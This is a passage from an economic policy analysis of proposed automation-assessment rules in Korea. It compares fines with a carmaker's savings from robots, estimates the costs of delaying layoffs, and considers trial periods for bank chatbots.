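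Small fines would not deter a carmaker that could save 32 million won a day by installing the robots. New York's maximum penalty for a single violation is about 2.2 million won a day, so the carmaker would still gain after paying it. The 10-million-won maximum in Korea's council law equals less than eight hours of savings. A law that required employers to wait would need to link penalties to the size of the investment or let the ministry order a halt.

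### What workers would gain in those three months

During the same three months, the company would spend 3.25 billion won to keep employing the 100 workers. That figure presumably includes insurance and benefits, so the workers would not receive all of it as take-home pay. This spending accounts for nearly all of the company's loss.

The cost to the economy depends on what the workers would do without the delay. If they would move straight to equally productive jobs, the delay would keep them from that work, and the economy would lose roughly the same 2.9 billion won. If they would be unemployed for those three months, the economy would lose almost nothing, since the factory would make the same cars either way. Korea's low rate of adult learning suggests that many would not find equally good work quickly.

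The time might also save some jobs. If the plant employs 2,000 people and 5 percent retire or leave each year, about 25 posts would become vacant in three months, and the company could offer them to a quarter of the 100 affected workers. With a year's notice, it could in principle find places for all 100, if they had the right skills. But those posts would no longer be open to young applicants.

A better assessment could also benefit the employer. A factory that discovers a mistake like the railway's before it moves its staff could save more than the assessment costs. Nobody knows how large this benefit is, because nobody has compared Korean companies that made such assessments with those that did not.

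Workers can get most of these benefits without delaying deployment if the assessment starts early enough. Hyundai announced its robots two years before the first was due to start work in Georgia. A company with that much time could finish a six-month study long before delivery, and its workers would have more than a year to retrain or apply for other posts. A deadline linked to the purchase order would therefore be a small burden for a well-prepared manufacturer, although it would have to reveal its staffing estimates earlier than it might like.

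Employers have less time to prepare when they adopt software. A bank can subscribe to a chatbot and have it answering customers within weeks, so even a one-month assessment might delay the launch. The law could let the bank test the chatbot on a small share of calls during the assessment, provided that it cut no jobs until the assessment was finished. The trial would also provide evidence that a study on paper could not, such as how many calls still needed a person and how much harder those calls were.
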